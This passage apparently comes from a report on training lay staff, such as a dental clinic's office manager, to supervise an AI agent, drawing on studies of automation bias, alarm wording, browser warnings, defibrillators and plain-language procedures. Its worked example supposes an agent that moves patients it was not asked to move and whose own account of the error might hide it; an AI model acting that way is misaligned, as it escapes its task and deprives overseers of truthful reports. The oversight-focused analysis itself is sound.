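
A simpler approach is to explain automation bias and hope that people will guard against it. In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA, Skitka first measured the strength of the bias. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They got about 89 of 100 events right, compared with 84 for the students without the aid. But the aid failed to announce six events, and the students using it missed 2.4 of those on average, compared with 0.2 for the students without it.

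The aid announced 94% of events, but the students believed, on average, that it announced 81%. It also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.9 of them, even though each contradicted a gauge or map that they knew was always accurate. A low estimate of a system's reliability evidently does not guarantee that people check it.

In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's recommendations and another that they had to. A third group was also told to verify, and had a lesson on the two kinds of error, missed events and wrong advice, and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation. Some worked alone and others with a partner who helped to monitor.

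Only the lesson had a measurable effect, and it only reduced how often students followed wrong advice. Students who had the lesson followed an average of 2.6 of 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.3 for those who were ordered to verify and 3.8 for those who only knew that they could. Students missed about 1.9 of 6 events in every condition Skitka tested.

| Remedy | Effect on checking | Effect on missing what the aid missed | Effect on following wrong advice |
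|---|---|---|---|
| Missed faults in practice (Bahner and colleagues) | More checking while no alarm sounds; no change in checking advice | 18% missed the first one, compared with 80% | None |
| Lesson on automation bias (Skitka) | Not measured | None | 2.6 of 6, compared with 3.8 |
| Order to verify every recommendation (Skitka) | Not measured | None | No reliable effect |
| "Verify" on the screen (Skitka) | Not measured | None | None |

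The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that experts are as prone to both as beginners. Skitka's result is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since students who had the lesson still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. Even so, a short explanation that reduces these errors by a third is worth giving, as long as nobody removes a safeguard because of it.

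Adding a second person does not make up for weak training either. In Skitka's experiment, pairs missed as much and followed as much wrong advice as people working alone. If the clinic's owner asks the receptionist to watch the agent too, he should not assume this doubles the chance of catching a mistake.

### Drivers of partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers and controls its speed under certain conditions, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Many of these drivers are lay operators, and the stop-and-call rule is of little use in the fast lane. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) compared what seven carmakers told such drivers around 2017. Most manuals and websites asked for a general state of mind, such as being alert, attentive or in control. A few were more specific. Mercedes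 listed speed, braking and staying in the lane, while BMW and Tesla required hands on the wheel.

General advice of this kind resembles the order to verify that participants received in Skitka's experiment, and that order had no reliable effect. The comparison is only suggestive, because a student using a joystick in an experiment has less at stake than a driver. But it gives little reason to expect that reading the manual will make drivers watch the road better.

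The map of connections may be more useful here too. Cabrall and colleagues found that most of these cars judged a driver's attention from the steering or the position in the lane, and that only Cadillac used a camera facing the driver. A driver who knows this can work out that a lack of warnings proves very little, because it may mean only that there is a hand on the wheel.

The warnings also escalated slowly for a car at motorway speed. In owners' videos of one Tesla system, the edge of the display began to pulse two seconds after the first message, beeps followed at fifteen seconds, and after thirty the car disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive. At 110 km/h, a car travels more than 900 metres in thirty seconds. The warnings can regain the attention of a driver whose mind has wandered, but they don't protect against a hazard 100 metres ahead, which the driver has to notice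 without help.

Cabrall and colleagues also sorted the recommendations in influential research on keeping people attentive to automation. About half of the studies proposed conditioning the operator's behaviour, a category that includes training, selection and game-like rewards. Around 70% or more proposed designs that support the operator's thinking or make use of the surroundings. Fewer than 5% proposed doing without the supervisory role. These percentages measure how often researchers recommended each approach and don't indicate how well it works.

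The spacecraft experiments suggest what driver training should contain. If practice with one kind of failure does not carry over to another, drivers need simulator sessions in which the car fails to detect an obstacle and others in which it steers the wrong way with no sign of uncertainty. They would also have to practise taking over until they can do it quickly because, unlike the students, they do not have minutes to call up readings.

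### How long the training lasts

A week after training, Kieras and Bovair's students had forgotten little. The group given the explanation fell from 82% correct to 78%, and the group that learned by rote stayed at about 70%. However, the students had practised each procedure until they had done it correctly three times, and two tests then gave them more practice. A week is also short compared with the time between serious faults.

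The averages also obscure how poorly students handled some malfunctions. After the week, they ran the working panel correctly 87% to 99% of the time, but their success with the malfunctions ranged from 11% to 100%. The tests had presented each normal case four times as often as each malfunction. The imbalance is even greater at the clinic, where the manager looks at bookings every day but may have to stop the agent twice a year. She will therefore have the least practice with the procedure she needs most urgently.

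Williams and Whitmore (1959) studied electronics troubleshooting and found that people knew the most theory but performed worst immediately after training. Three years later, the same people knew the least theory and performed best. Presumably they had learned from the work itself. An operator whose system rarely fails can gain that experience only through regular practice of the kind Bainbridge recommended.

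In the spacecraft experiment, 80% of the students who had not met failures in practice overlooked the first fault the aid missed, but only 22% overlooked the second. The first failure had worked much like an unplanned refresher, bringing them almost level with the students who had met failures in practice. At the clinic, a real failure could mean a patient arriving for a root canal in a half-hour slot. A trainer can give the same reminder with a planted fault, without waiting for a real one.

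### A half-day session for the office manager

The plan below takes three and a half hours. The manager works on a copy of the clinic's system with invented patients, so nothing she or the agent does affects anyone outside the exercise.

| Minutes | What the manager does | What rests on experiments | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Draws a map of what the agent can reach, what each control cuts off and where she can see what it has done; answers questions until all are right | Knowing the connections helped students operate a panel and work out procedures | That a map of permissions helps as a wiring diagram did |
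| 40 | Does real tasks with a short guide while the agent can draft and propose but not send or pay | Minimal manuals and blocked functions helped people learn email and word processing | Which permissions to switch off, and for how long |
| 30 | Practises stopping the agent, checking what it has done and calling for help, until she gets each right three times running | Procedures made control of a simulated plant steadier | The stop-and-call rule, and the choice of procedures |
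| 15 | Takes a break | None | All of it |
| 15 | Learns about automation bias, with one example of a missed problem and one of wrong advice | The lesson reduced the following of wrong advice by a third | The examples |
| 50 | Reviews forty bookings, emails and proposals, some of them wrong, and hears after each batch what she missed | Missed faults in practice led to more checking and fewer misses; false diagnoses led to closer checking of diagnoses | The number and kind of failures |
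| 30 | Telephones a "patient", cancels an order and reports the incident, with the owner present | None | All of it |

The fifty minutes of failures are the most important part of the session. The trainer might plant three silent defects, such as a root canal in a half-hour slot, and three bad proposals, such as an order for forty boxes of anaesthetic with a note about a coming shortage. Each proposal should contradict something the manager can look up, such as the stock list, so that she practises both looking and believing what she sees, which some of the spacecraft students failed to do. If she catches the defects but approves the order, she needs more practice with proposals, even if her total score is good.

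The owner attends the last half hour to authorise her to stop the agent and to accept in advance the backlog of email that would result.

Six failures in forty items is far more than the manager will see at work. The spacecraft students had three failures of the aid in 100 minutes. In the earlier calculation for the clinic, the alarm missed one harmful action in four weeks, which the manager had to find unaided. Complacency may set in after a few quiet weeks, but neither Bahner's nor Skitka's students supervised their systems long enough to show how quickly that happens.

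The clinic could therefore plant one fault a month in the record of a fictitious patient and note whether she finds it. That would double the number of unannounced problems she has to find and take a few minutes' work for whoever plants them. The monthly interval is a guess. If she misses two in a row, the clinic should repeat the failure practice and plant the next ones sooner.

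## Experiments and trials on alarms that give instructions

When an alarm gives instructions, the office manager has less to remember between the rare occasions when she has to stop the agent. Some browser warnings and defibrillators work this way, and researchers have tested both on people with little or no training.

### What an alarm response procedure contains

In the process industries such instructions are compulsory. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart IEC 62682 require alarm response procedures to be "readily accessible to the operator", according to exida, which sells software for producing them. A typical procedure has nine items. Five of them identify the alarm: its tag name (a code for the sensor), its description, its type (such as "high" or "low"), its setpoint (the value that triggers it) and its class (a group of alarms that the plant handles under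 the same rules). An operator needs the other four in order to act:

- the potential causes
- the action to take
- the time available
- the consequence of doing nothing

An invented alarm on a town's water tower shows how much these four add. A control system might display this by default:

> LT-204 LO-LO 1.8 M

The same alarm with the four items would read:

> The water tower is almost empty. Start the standby pump now. If the level keeps falling, the hospital will lose water in about 40 minutes. The main pump has probably stopped, or a pipe has burst.

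The engineer who installed the sensor could work out most of the second message from the first, but a caretaker on the night shift would have to ring the engineer while the tower emptied.

Writing down the consequence also shows whether the message should be an alarm. Nasby (2013), in *Introduction to ISA18.2 Alarm Management Training*, teaches that ignoring an alarm must have a defined consequence, and that a message without one should be removed from the alarm system. If the clinic's supplier can't finish the sentence "If you do nothing, ...", the message is only a notification.

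Plants get the content of these instructions from their own staff. When a company reviews its alarms, exida recommends recording what the most experienced operators would do about each one and making that available to everyone. At the clinic, the manager and the supplier would have to write the procedure together, because the manager knows what to do about a patient with the wrong appointment time, while the supplier knows how to stop the agent from sending texts. exida also suggests letting operators open a procedure when no alarm is active so that they can study it, which the manager could do when the clinic is quiet.

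The nine items don't include how a lay operator can tell when the situation has returned to normal. *Alarm handling* (2011), an Energy Institute briefing note for companies, says that anyone who answers an alarm should be able to tell this. An experienced plant operator can see it from the other instruments, but the caretaker needs another sentence, such as "The danger is over when the level is above 3 metres."

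None of this is experimental evidence. The manual for CS-Studio, a control-room software package, simply raises the question of how operators could react effectively to alarms without guidance. The question is reasonable, but a message can contain all the right information and still not change what people do.

### Browser warnings

Browser makers can test a warning on millions of people, most of whom have no technical training. When a browser cannot confirm that its connection to a website is private, it stops loading the page and displays a warning. Someone may be intercepting the connection, or the website's owner may have configured the site badly. The user can turn back or continue anyway.

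In 2014 Google's Chrome browser had a warning that mentioned a server, a certificate and an untrusted entity. By a standard readability formula, understanding it required about eleven years of schooling. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues at Google set out to write one that people would understand (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). They followed the published advice on warnings, removed every technical term from the main text and lowered the reading level to about six and a half years of schooling. The new heading was "Your connection is not private", followed by a sentence explaining that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords.

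They also changed the design to favour the safe choice. They made the button for going back bright blue, and a user who wanted to continue had to click "Advanced" and then find a plain text link.

The researchers tested the text and the design separately on users of pre-release versions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings in each condition.

| Text | Design | Warnings after which the user turned back |
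|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new design nearly doubled safe choices, but better wording alone made almost no difference. The button for continuing was slightly larger with the new text, which may have hidden a small effect of the wording. After Google released the grey version to all users, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

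Understanding improved much less. The team showed pictures of the warnings to people on other websites and collected 7,537 answers, one from each person. One question asked what might happen if they ignored the error while checking their email, and they could answer that the computer might get malware or, correctly, that a hacker might read the email. The correct answer was chosen by 37.7% with the old Chrome text and 49.2% with the new text, which is no better than chance. When the picture showed a bank's website, only 18% chose the correct answer, that bank statements were at risk, with either text. Most people thought everything was at risk, including the documents on their own computer.

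Felt and colleagues attribute this partly to conflicting advice. Experts recommend that a warning be brief, simple and free of jargon, but also specific and complete, and one short paragraph cannot be all of these. Users also decide quickly. In earlier field data, Chrome users decided within 2.1 seconds for half of these warnings, which is long enough to read perhaps eight words.

The result is somewhat encouraging for anyone setting a literacy requirement. As with Stanton's overheated pump, one action is safe whatever the cause. Turning back from a suspicious page never exposes a password, so Google could make it the prominent choice for everybody. Holding a batch of text messages for ten minutes at the clinic is similarly safe.

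Many of her decisions have no such default. If the agent proposes a $620 order of anaesthetic, refusing it might leave the dentist without any on Thursday. A large blue "Refuse" button would lead her to refuse more often, and some of those refusals would be mistakes. She needs to judge the order from the stock level and the week's appointments, and no design can replace that judgement. The minimum competence needed to respond to an alarm therefore depends on whether its designer can identify a safe action in advance.

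The Chrome figures also measure how often users obeyed a warning, which was not always the right choice. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so they don't know whether users turned back more often when the attack was real. They also couldn't count the people who gave up and opened the page in another browser. Still, people seem to have some sense of when to worry. In the survey, they rated an attack as more likely to succeed when the task was paying bills online than when it was watching a film, whichever warning they saw.

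Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, later also tried to improve both understanding and behaviour. Its *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes a new warning in plainer language, with a paragraph headed "What can you do about it?". Mozilla reports that the warning met its goals, which included comprehension, safe choices and keeping people from switching to another browser. This is a company's account of its own product, but it suggests that a warning can be understood better than Google's was.

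### Naming the action

Mozilla's added paragraph is consistent with older research on warnings to the public. Felt and colleagues cite a finding that people are more likely to follow the instruction "open a window" than "use in a well-ventilated room". Both warn of the same fumes, but "open a window" names a physical action, while the other wording leaves readers to work out whether the room is ventilated well enough and what to do if it isn't.

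Information without an instruction often doesn't change what people do. The same review gives the example of nutrition labels, which people may read without then choosing the healthier product. The comparison with an alarm is loose, since shoppers don't usually face a deadline, but many software messages also lack an instruction. For example, "Unusual activity detected in your account" is accurate, but the manager can't learn from it what to do.

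However, a wrong instruction can do harm. Someone who obeys "open a window" when the smoke is outside lets it in. A message that reports only a fact leaves the operator free to choose a sensible response. The more specific the instruction, the more certain the designer must be that it suits every situation in which the alarm can sound.

### How false alarms affect the response

Most browser warnings about private connections have harmless causes. Felt's slides on the same project, *Improving SSL warnings*, list some of them, including a wrong clock on the user's computer, antivirus software, and the login page of a public wireless network. Warnings about malware and fake websites are right much more often.

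In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Firefox users ignored a tenth of the warnings about malware and fake websites, and a third of the warnings that a connection might not be private. Chrome users ignored a quarter of the first kind and about 70% of the second. In both browsers, people more often ignored the kind of warning that was more often false.

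The cry-wolf effect would predict this, but the records don't prove that it was the cause, because the two kinds of warning also looked different. The false alarm rate can't explain everything. Chrome users ignored twice as many connection warnings as Firefox users, although they were presumably visiting much the same websites. When Google briefly displayed Firefox's warning in Chrome, the share of users who turned back rose to 44%. Felt and colleagues attributed a third to a half of the gap between the browsers to design.

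The clinic's manager faces a harder case than either group. In the earlier calculation, she gets five or six alarms a day, and eleven in twelve are false. Chrome's new warning design stayed effective for months, but most Chrome users see at most one of these warnings a month. That result gives little assurance that a blue button would still work the hundredth time she saw it in four weeks.

Control rooms have had this problem for decades. The Energy Institute quotes a standard handbook on industrial safety, which says that operators faced with too many alarms start to ignore them and may even disconnect them. At one petrochemical plant, nine alarms accounted for 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, and the average alarm rate fell by 26%. The Energy Institute's note does not report whether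 the operators responded better afterwards.

An experiment with nuclear operators suggests that reducing the number of alarms might not improve performance, at least in the short run. For the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), six two-person crews of professional operators each worked through sixteen simulated disturbances. The researchers varied how the screens displayed the alarms and how many the computer filtered out. Some filters removed about half of the alarms and others about three quarters. The crews strongly preferred the version with the fewest alarms, and they found nothing important among those it removed. But they handled every disturbance well in every version, and the filtering had little effect on their performance.

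According to the researchers, the operators adapted because all the alarm systems were well designed and there were plenty of other instruments to consult. A lay operator lacks both those instruments and the experience to use them. With only six crews, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. And it tested clutter during a simulated emergency, which is too short for operators to lose trust in the system as they could over weeks of false alarms.

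The operators asked for the filtered alarms to be kept on a separate list, so that they could check them when they needed to confirm what was happening. Likewise, if the clinic's supplier hides alarms that are usually false, the manager should still be able to find them, and so should anyone investigating a hidden alarm that turned out to be true.

### The defibrillator

An automated external defibrillator is a portable device that gives an electric shock to someone whose heart has stopped pumping blood. The user switches it on and follows spoken prompts to stick two pads on the patient's chest. The device then analyses the heart rhythm and charges only if it finds a rhythm that a shock can correct. Semi-automatic models prompt the user to press a button to deliver the shock, while fully automatic models deliver it without a button press.

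The automated external defibrillator may be the best-studied example of a lay person operating an automated system in an emergency, though it is older automation and does not involve language models. Its user also has no time to wait for an expert. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, cite estimates that defibrillation works in 85% of cases within the first minute, and that each further minute without treatment lowers the survival rate by 10%.

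#### Tests on manikins

In 1999 Gundry and colleagues compared fifteen sixth-graders with trained professionals using a defibrillator in a mock cardiac arrest. The children took an average of 90 seconds to deliver the shock, and all of them placed the pads in the required area. CBS News reported that they were almost as efficient as paramedics. The children had first received brief instructions on how to remove the pads and where to put them, which is the part people most often get wrong. The study therefore doesn't show that the device needs no training, though people often cite it as proof of that.

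Beckers and colleagues tested 236 medical students who had received no instructions. The students were in their first weeks at university, before any relevant teaching, although 28 had earlier training as paramedics or nurses. Each student entered a room with a manikin and a training defibrillator. They repeated the test a week later, after a fifteen-minute lecture on defibrillation in general.

| Measure | No instruction | After the lecture |
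|---|---|---|
| Average time to shock | 81 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Pads in the right place | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Stayed clear of the patient during the shock | 94.1% | 97% |

Without instruction, 226 of the 236 students delivered a shock. The later improvement can't be attributed to the lecture alone, because the students had also used the device once by then and the experiment had no group that practised without a lecture.

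The experimenters made the task easier by telling each student that the patient was unconscious and not breathing, and that the device in front of them might help. In a shopping centre, someone has to notice that a man on a bench is not asleep, decide that it is serious and find the device. Of the six tasks of supervision, the students only had to carry out the correction, because the experimenters had already identified the problem and made most of the decisions.

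Even after the lecture, three students failed, all with the fully automatic model. The voice prompts confused them, and they switched the device off while trying to press a shock button. An operator who expects to act may press whatever button is available. If the clinic's agent is about to undo its own mistake, the message should make clear that the manager need not do anything, and "Turn agent off" should not be the nearest button.

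#### Trials with real patients

*Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Hallstrom and Ornato, 2004) reports on the Public Access Defibrillation trial, which ran from 2000 to 2003 at 993 sites in North America, such as shopping centres, recreation centres and blocks of flats. More than 19,000 volunteers took part, none of whom had a job that involved medical emergencies. At half the sites, chosen at random, volunteers learned only cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which keeps some blood moving by pressing on the chest. At the other half, they also learned to use a defibrillator, which the site kept within three minutes' reach.

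At the sites with defibrillators, 30 of 128 people with a confirmed cardiac arrest survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 of 107 at the other sites. That is twice as many survivors, though the statistical uncertainty ranges from 7% more to almost four times as many. The defibrillator sites also had more volunteers on average (23 compared with 18), which may have contributed.

In a trial with thousands of lay operators, nobody gave a patient an inappropriate shock. NHLBI's *Public Access Defibrillation (PAD) Community Trial*, a summary by the American heart institute that sponsored the trial, adds that no volunteer received an accidental shock. The harm was mostly temporary distress among volunteers, along with some thefts of the devices.

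The trial cannot show how little training would be enough. The volunteers trained until they were competent, then had a refresher after three to six months and at least one more later. Everyone at the comparison sites had trained too, so the trial only compared two kinds of training.

The training is rarely needed. A site could expect one cardiac arrest that called for treatment every 7.4 years, while almost 19% of the volunteers left each year, so only about a fifth of a site's original volunteers would still be there when the average emergency came. Refresher courses and new recruits maintained the skill, and the device gives its spoken prompts whoever is on duty. A small clinic likewise loses its manager's training when she leaves, but the alarm text remains.

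Walling, a physician who summarised the trial for family doctors, notes that there were few extra survivors for so many sites, and doubts that this was the best use of the money. Two people survived in residential buildings, one in each group. According to NHLBI, these buildings had 29% of the treatable arrests and 5% of the survivors.

A later trial put defibrillators in the homes of people who had survived a particular type of heart attack, while the control group relied on CPR and calling an ambulance. MDedge, a medical news service, reports that after about three years 222 of 3,495 patients with a defibrillator (6.4%) had died, compared with 228 of 3,506 without one (6.5%). The defibrillators made no detectable difference to the death rate.

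The device was no harder to use than before, and there were again no recorded inappropriate shocks. The American College of Cardiology (2013) explains that most of the deaths had causes other than the heart, that good medication had made cardiac arrests rare, and that very few resuscitations took place at home. Only about half of the cardiac arrests at home were witnessed, and clear prompts cannot help a person who collapses alone. Likewise, if the clinic's agent works through the night and its alarms appear on a screen at the empty front desk, clear wording cannot help until someone reads them in the morning.

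#### Where people still go wrong

*Learning in a crisis moment*, a trial of how bystanders give an antidote for drug overdoses, concludes from earlier research that most untrained people cannot operate a defibrillator effectively. Beckers and colleagues judged untrained users more favourably, and differences in device design explain much of the disagreement. People did badly with models that had to be switched on by hand, gave minimal or only implicit instructions, or had no picture of where the pads go. They did best with specific spoken prompts and clear diagrams.

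Results also depend on how strictly pad placement is marked. In *Effect of patient clothing removal with scissors on time to defibrillation*, Omatsu, Matsuyama and colleagues (2026) tested 40 Japanese students on a manikin dressed in a T-shirt and a buttoned shirt. Most had taken a basic course. Only 10% placed the front pad correctly, and 55% the side pad. This team required the pad's edges to stay within set lines on the body, whereas Beckers and colleagues had accepted a pad that covered half of the target area.

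Trained people are not much better than lay people at placing defibrillator pads. In *Defibrillation pad placement accuracy among Advanced Life Support instructors*, the instructors placed only a fifth to a third of the pads correctly, and those who rated themselves highly did no better than the rest. Pad placement is a weak point in the task itself, so a course for lay people can't be relied on to fix it.

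Omatsu and colleagues also told half of their students to cut the clothes off with scissors. In this small experiment, the instruction added about 24 seconds and did not improve the placement of the pads, even though it sounds sensible and scissors are a common accessory in defibrillator kits. Any line in an alarm procedure could likewise add time without helping, so each one deserves suspicion. It was still unknown in 2022 whether longer spoken instructions reduce errors, according to *Effects of automated external defibrillators on hands-off intervals in lay rescuers*.

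A human helper can make up for some of these weaknesses or add to them. In *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, 90 people used a defibrillator either alone, with telephone guidance or with video-call guidance. Those on a video call performed best. People working alone were slow to switch the device on and misplaced the pads. A helper can correct the position of the pads only by seeing them.

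Smith, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *The use of drone-delivered Automated External Defibrillators in the emergency response*, had drones deliver a defibrillator to people who were giving CPR to a manikin while talking to an emergency call-handler. Nine participants received one, and two never managed to attach it. The device's prompts and the call-handler's instructions often conflicted or were out of sync, and the call-handler had no guidance for that model. Fetching the device took 16 seconds, but CPR was interrupted for two and a half minutes in all, mostly while people struggled to open and use the device. If the clinic's manager rings the supplier about an alarm, the person who answers should be able to see the same message she sees.

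#### What the device does for its operator

The safety record makes sense once the work is divided between the person and the machine.

| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the emergency and fetch the device | Person | Nobody saw about half of the cardiac arrests at home |
| Place the pads | Person | 86% correct by a lenient standard (Beckers and colleagues); 10% and 55% by a strict one (Omatsu and colleagues) |
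| Judge whether a shock would help | Device | No inappropriate shocks (Hallstrom and Ornato) |
| Keep clear during the shock | Person | 94% of untrained students did (Beckers and colleagues) |

The defibrillator does the hard part, which is reading the heart rhythm. Its shock button has no effect unless it has found a rhythm to correct, so even a slow or clumsy operator can hardly shock a healthy heart. Some people still make mistakes that the device does not prevent, such as touching the patient during the shock.

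The defibrillator is good evidence that a lay person can operate a system whose designers have removed the hardest judgement and the worst mistake, but poor evidence that a lay person can supervise any system that gives clear instructions. The defibrillator's designers could remove them because a heart rhythm is measurable and doctors agree on which rhythms need a shock. A program can likewise detect some of the agent's faults, such as paying twice for one of the clinic's orders or being about to send an email to 1,900 people. It can't measure the tact of a reply to a patient, so the manager still has to judge that herself.

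### Rewriting an alarm for the clinic

The alarm to rewrite is the one for the three patients the agent moved without being asked, whose text messages go out in ten minutes. The supplier's version reads as follows, with two buttons marked "OK" and "Cancel":

> WARNING: Scheduling exception. 3 records modified outside task scope. Outbound SMS queue active. Please review.

It is accurate, and someone who knows the software could act on it. The table gives a replacement for each line. The patients and times are invented.

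| Original | Rewritten | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Scheduling exception" | "The agent moved three patients you did not ask it to move." | She knows what a moved patient is, and a "scheduling exception" could be anything. |
| "3 records modified outside task scope" | "Tomorrow: Ana Ruiz, 2:00 to 3:30. Tom Birch, 3:00 to 2:00. Lena Okafor, 4:00 to 3:00." | With names and times she can use what she knows about the patients, without opening the appointment book. |
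| "Outbound SMS queue active" | "Texts with the new times go out at 1:50 pm today." | This is the time available. A clock time stays correct if she sees the alarm late, while "in ten minutes" does not. |
| Nothing | "If you do nothing, all three will get these new times. You cannot recall a text." | This is the consequence of doing nothing, and it tells her whether to leave the patient at the desk. |
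| "Please review" | "Press Hold texts now." | Like "open a window", it names one physical action. It is safe whatever the cause. |
| "OK" and "Cancel" | A large blue button, "Hold texts", and a small link, "Send them anyway" | "Cancel" might mean the texts, the appointments or the alarm. In Chrome, the design of the choices changed behaviour far more than the text did. |
| Nothing | "Then choose Keep or Put back for each patient." | She can take her time over this once the texts are on hold, so it comes second. |
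| Nothing | "The texts are on hold when this box turns green." | She can tell that the urgent part is over. |
| Nothing | "Still not green at 1:48? Ring the three patients." Their numbers follow. | The button may fail. This fallback needs only a telephone. |
| Nothing | "Probable cause: the agent was closing gaps in the afternoon." | The standards include the cause, but she doesn't need it to act, so it goes near the end. |
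| Nothing | A link, "Details for the supplier", with the alarm's code and the rule that triggered it | The helpline will want these, and they would slow her down at the top. |

The rewritten alarm is much longer than the original, which is a problem because Chrome users often decide in two seconds. To address this, the first sentence, the deadline and the blue button should appear at the top of the screen in large type, so that the supervisor can act after reading about twenty words. She can read the rest in the minutes after she presses the button.

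If the new text cuts the decision from six minutes to one, and the single button cuts the action from three minutes to one, an untrained manager needs seven minutes instead of the fourteen in the earlier time budget. A trained manager with the old alarm also needs seven. These are guesses, but the clinic can easily check them by showing the alarm to the receptionist on a practice system and timing her.

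The agent should not write this message, because its account may hide the mistake. The message should use fixed sentences that the manager and the supplier have agreed on, with the names and times taken directly from the appointment book and the deadline from the texting service. A language model could draft the line about the probable cause, since nothing she does in the first ten minutes depends on it.

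No wording helps if she doesn't look at the screen in those ten minutes. The supplier could solve this by automatically holding the texts whenever the agent moves a patient it was not asked to move, and releasing them only when she agrees. The fourth line would then read: "If you do nothing, the texts stay on hold and the patients will come at their old times." She would still have to correct the appointment book, but she would have until tomorrow afternoon.

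## Studies of plain-language procedures

An alarm can name one urgent action, such as holding the text messages. The office manager then has to find out what else the agent changed, correct it and decide when to restart the agent. She may have to do this only twice a year, probably with a patient at the desk, so she needs the steps in writing.

### What makes a procedure followable

This invented instruction resembles many in software manuals:

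> Affected records should be reverted after verifying that outbound messages have been suspended, escalating if necessary.

An engineer could follow it. A version for someone who does not understand the system might begin like this:

In this procedure, the supervisor presses **Hold all**, and the box turns green. If the box is not green after one minute, the supervisor rings the helpline and does no more steps. If it is green, the supervisor puts the first patient on the list back to the old time.

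Each step now has one main action. The manager has to look away from the page to act, and if a sentence contains two actions, she may do one, come back to the next sentence and miss the other.

In a plain-language procedure, the condition comes before the action, because someone who reads "Press Resume if the appointment book is correct" may press the button before reaching the "if".

The first step ends with a visible sign that it worked, the same green box as in the rewritten alarm.

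The page now replaces "escalating if necessary" with a stated point at which the manager should stop and call someone, because she lacks the knowledge to judge what is necessary. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reported that language misunderstandings in aircraft maintenance usually came to light because the mechanic asked for help or looked perplexed. The manager may be alone at the desk, with no colleague to notice that she is confused, so the page has to specify when she should call.

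### Simplified Technical English

The aerospace industry has turned some of this advice into a standard, ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English. It is a controlled language, which means it restricts the words and grammar of ordinary English. ASD, the European aerospace and defence association that owns it, traces it to a request from airlines in the late 1970s. Their maintenance manuals were in English, but 80% of the airlines were from countries where English was not the main language.

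The current edition, from January 2025, has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, most of them with one meaning and one part of speech. *Term checker rules for ASD-STE100 issue 9*, a guide to software that checks texts against the standard, includes these rules:

- Write instructions as commands.
- Write one instruction per sentence, unless two actions happen at the same time.
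- Use at most 20 words in each sentence.
- Do not leave out words or use contractions to make a sentence shorter.

The dictionary is equally strict. For example, according to TechScribe's *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English*, writers may use "make sure" but not "verify", "check", "confirm" or "ensure". The restriction also helps a lay reader, because "Make sure that the waiting list is empty" includes the result the manager has to see, which "Check the waiting list" leaves out.

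Writers may add technical nouns and verbs from their own industry. This works for mechanics, who know what a bleed valve is, but it could also allow "outbound SMS queue", which the manager wouldn't understand. A procedure for lay operators has to restrict technical terms too, preferably to the labels on the screen.

ASD's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the standard is not for general-purpose writing, though other writers can adopt principles such as short sentences and the active voice.

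### Experiments on Simplified English

Aviation adopted the language, then called Simplified English, before anyone had tested it properly. Jahchan (2016) quotes a critic who asked in 1988 what readability research it was based on. Experiments followed in the mid-1990s.

Holmback, Shubert and Spyridakis (1996), in *Issues in Conducting Empirical Evaluations of Controlled Languages*, describe a study they had published the year before. They gave each of 130 engineering students one of two Boeing maintenance procedures, either in the original wording or in Simplified English. The students had 30 minutes to read the procedure, answer 20 questions and identify where in the document each answer was.

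Students who read the Simplified English version of one procedure understood significantly more and found more of the answers, but Simplified English made no difference with the other procedure. The researchers re-examined the documents and found that the first procedure was harder. Non-native speakers of English gained most, although there were too few of them for a statistical comparison with native speakers. Simplified English did not make students significantly faster, but they had no reason to hurry.

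Chervak, Drury and Ouellette then tested 175 licensed mechanics at eight airline sites in a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published in its *Phase VI Progress Report* (1996). The mechanics had an average of 13 years' experience. Each received one of four real workcards, the instruction sheets for a maintenance job, and answered about 20 questions on it.

| Mechanics | Wrong answers, original text | Wrong answers, Simplified English |
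|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers (157) | 17% | 15% |
| Non-native speakers (18) | 31% | 13% |
| All (175) | 18% | 14% |

With Simplified English, the non-native speakers did as well as the native speakers, whose own improvement could have been due to chance. Only nine non-native speakers read each version, so the size of their gain is uncertain, but the gain is consistent with the result from the students.

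The effect of rewriting also depended on the card's difficulty. Wrong answers fell from nearly a fifth to 11% on the two difficult cards but stayed at nearly a fifth on the two easy ones. Before rewriting, the easy cards had sentences averaging 8 to 13 words and few passive verbs. The difficult cards had sentences averaging 17 to 19 words, and a quarter or more of their verbs were passive. Rewriting may have achieved little on the easy cards because they were already fairly plain.

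The mechanics who were native speakers gained less from plain wording than those who were not. The case for plain wording is therefore stronger for a temporary receptionist whose first language is Polish than for the office manager, if she is a native speaker. All the mechanics knew the equipment, so neither group closely resembles a lay operator.

In a later experiment, Chervak and Drury had experienced and inexperienced people perform maintenance tasks on a small engine rather than answer questions about them. They made the fewest errors with Simplified English, more with the original instructions, and the most with a hybrid of the two. The benefit of Simplified English did not depend on their experience or the difficulty of the task. A clinic that rewrites only half of its supplier's instructions could therefore see more errors than one that rewrites none.

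However, later tests at maintenance sites in Asia, Latin America, Europe and the United States covered several remedies for language errors, including Simplified English, and only translation and language training proved effective. For the receptionist, a Polish version might be better than simpler English.

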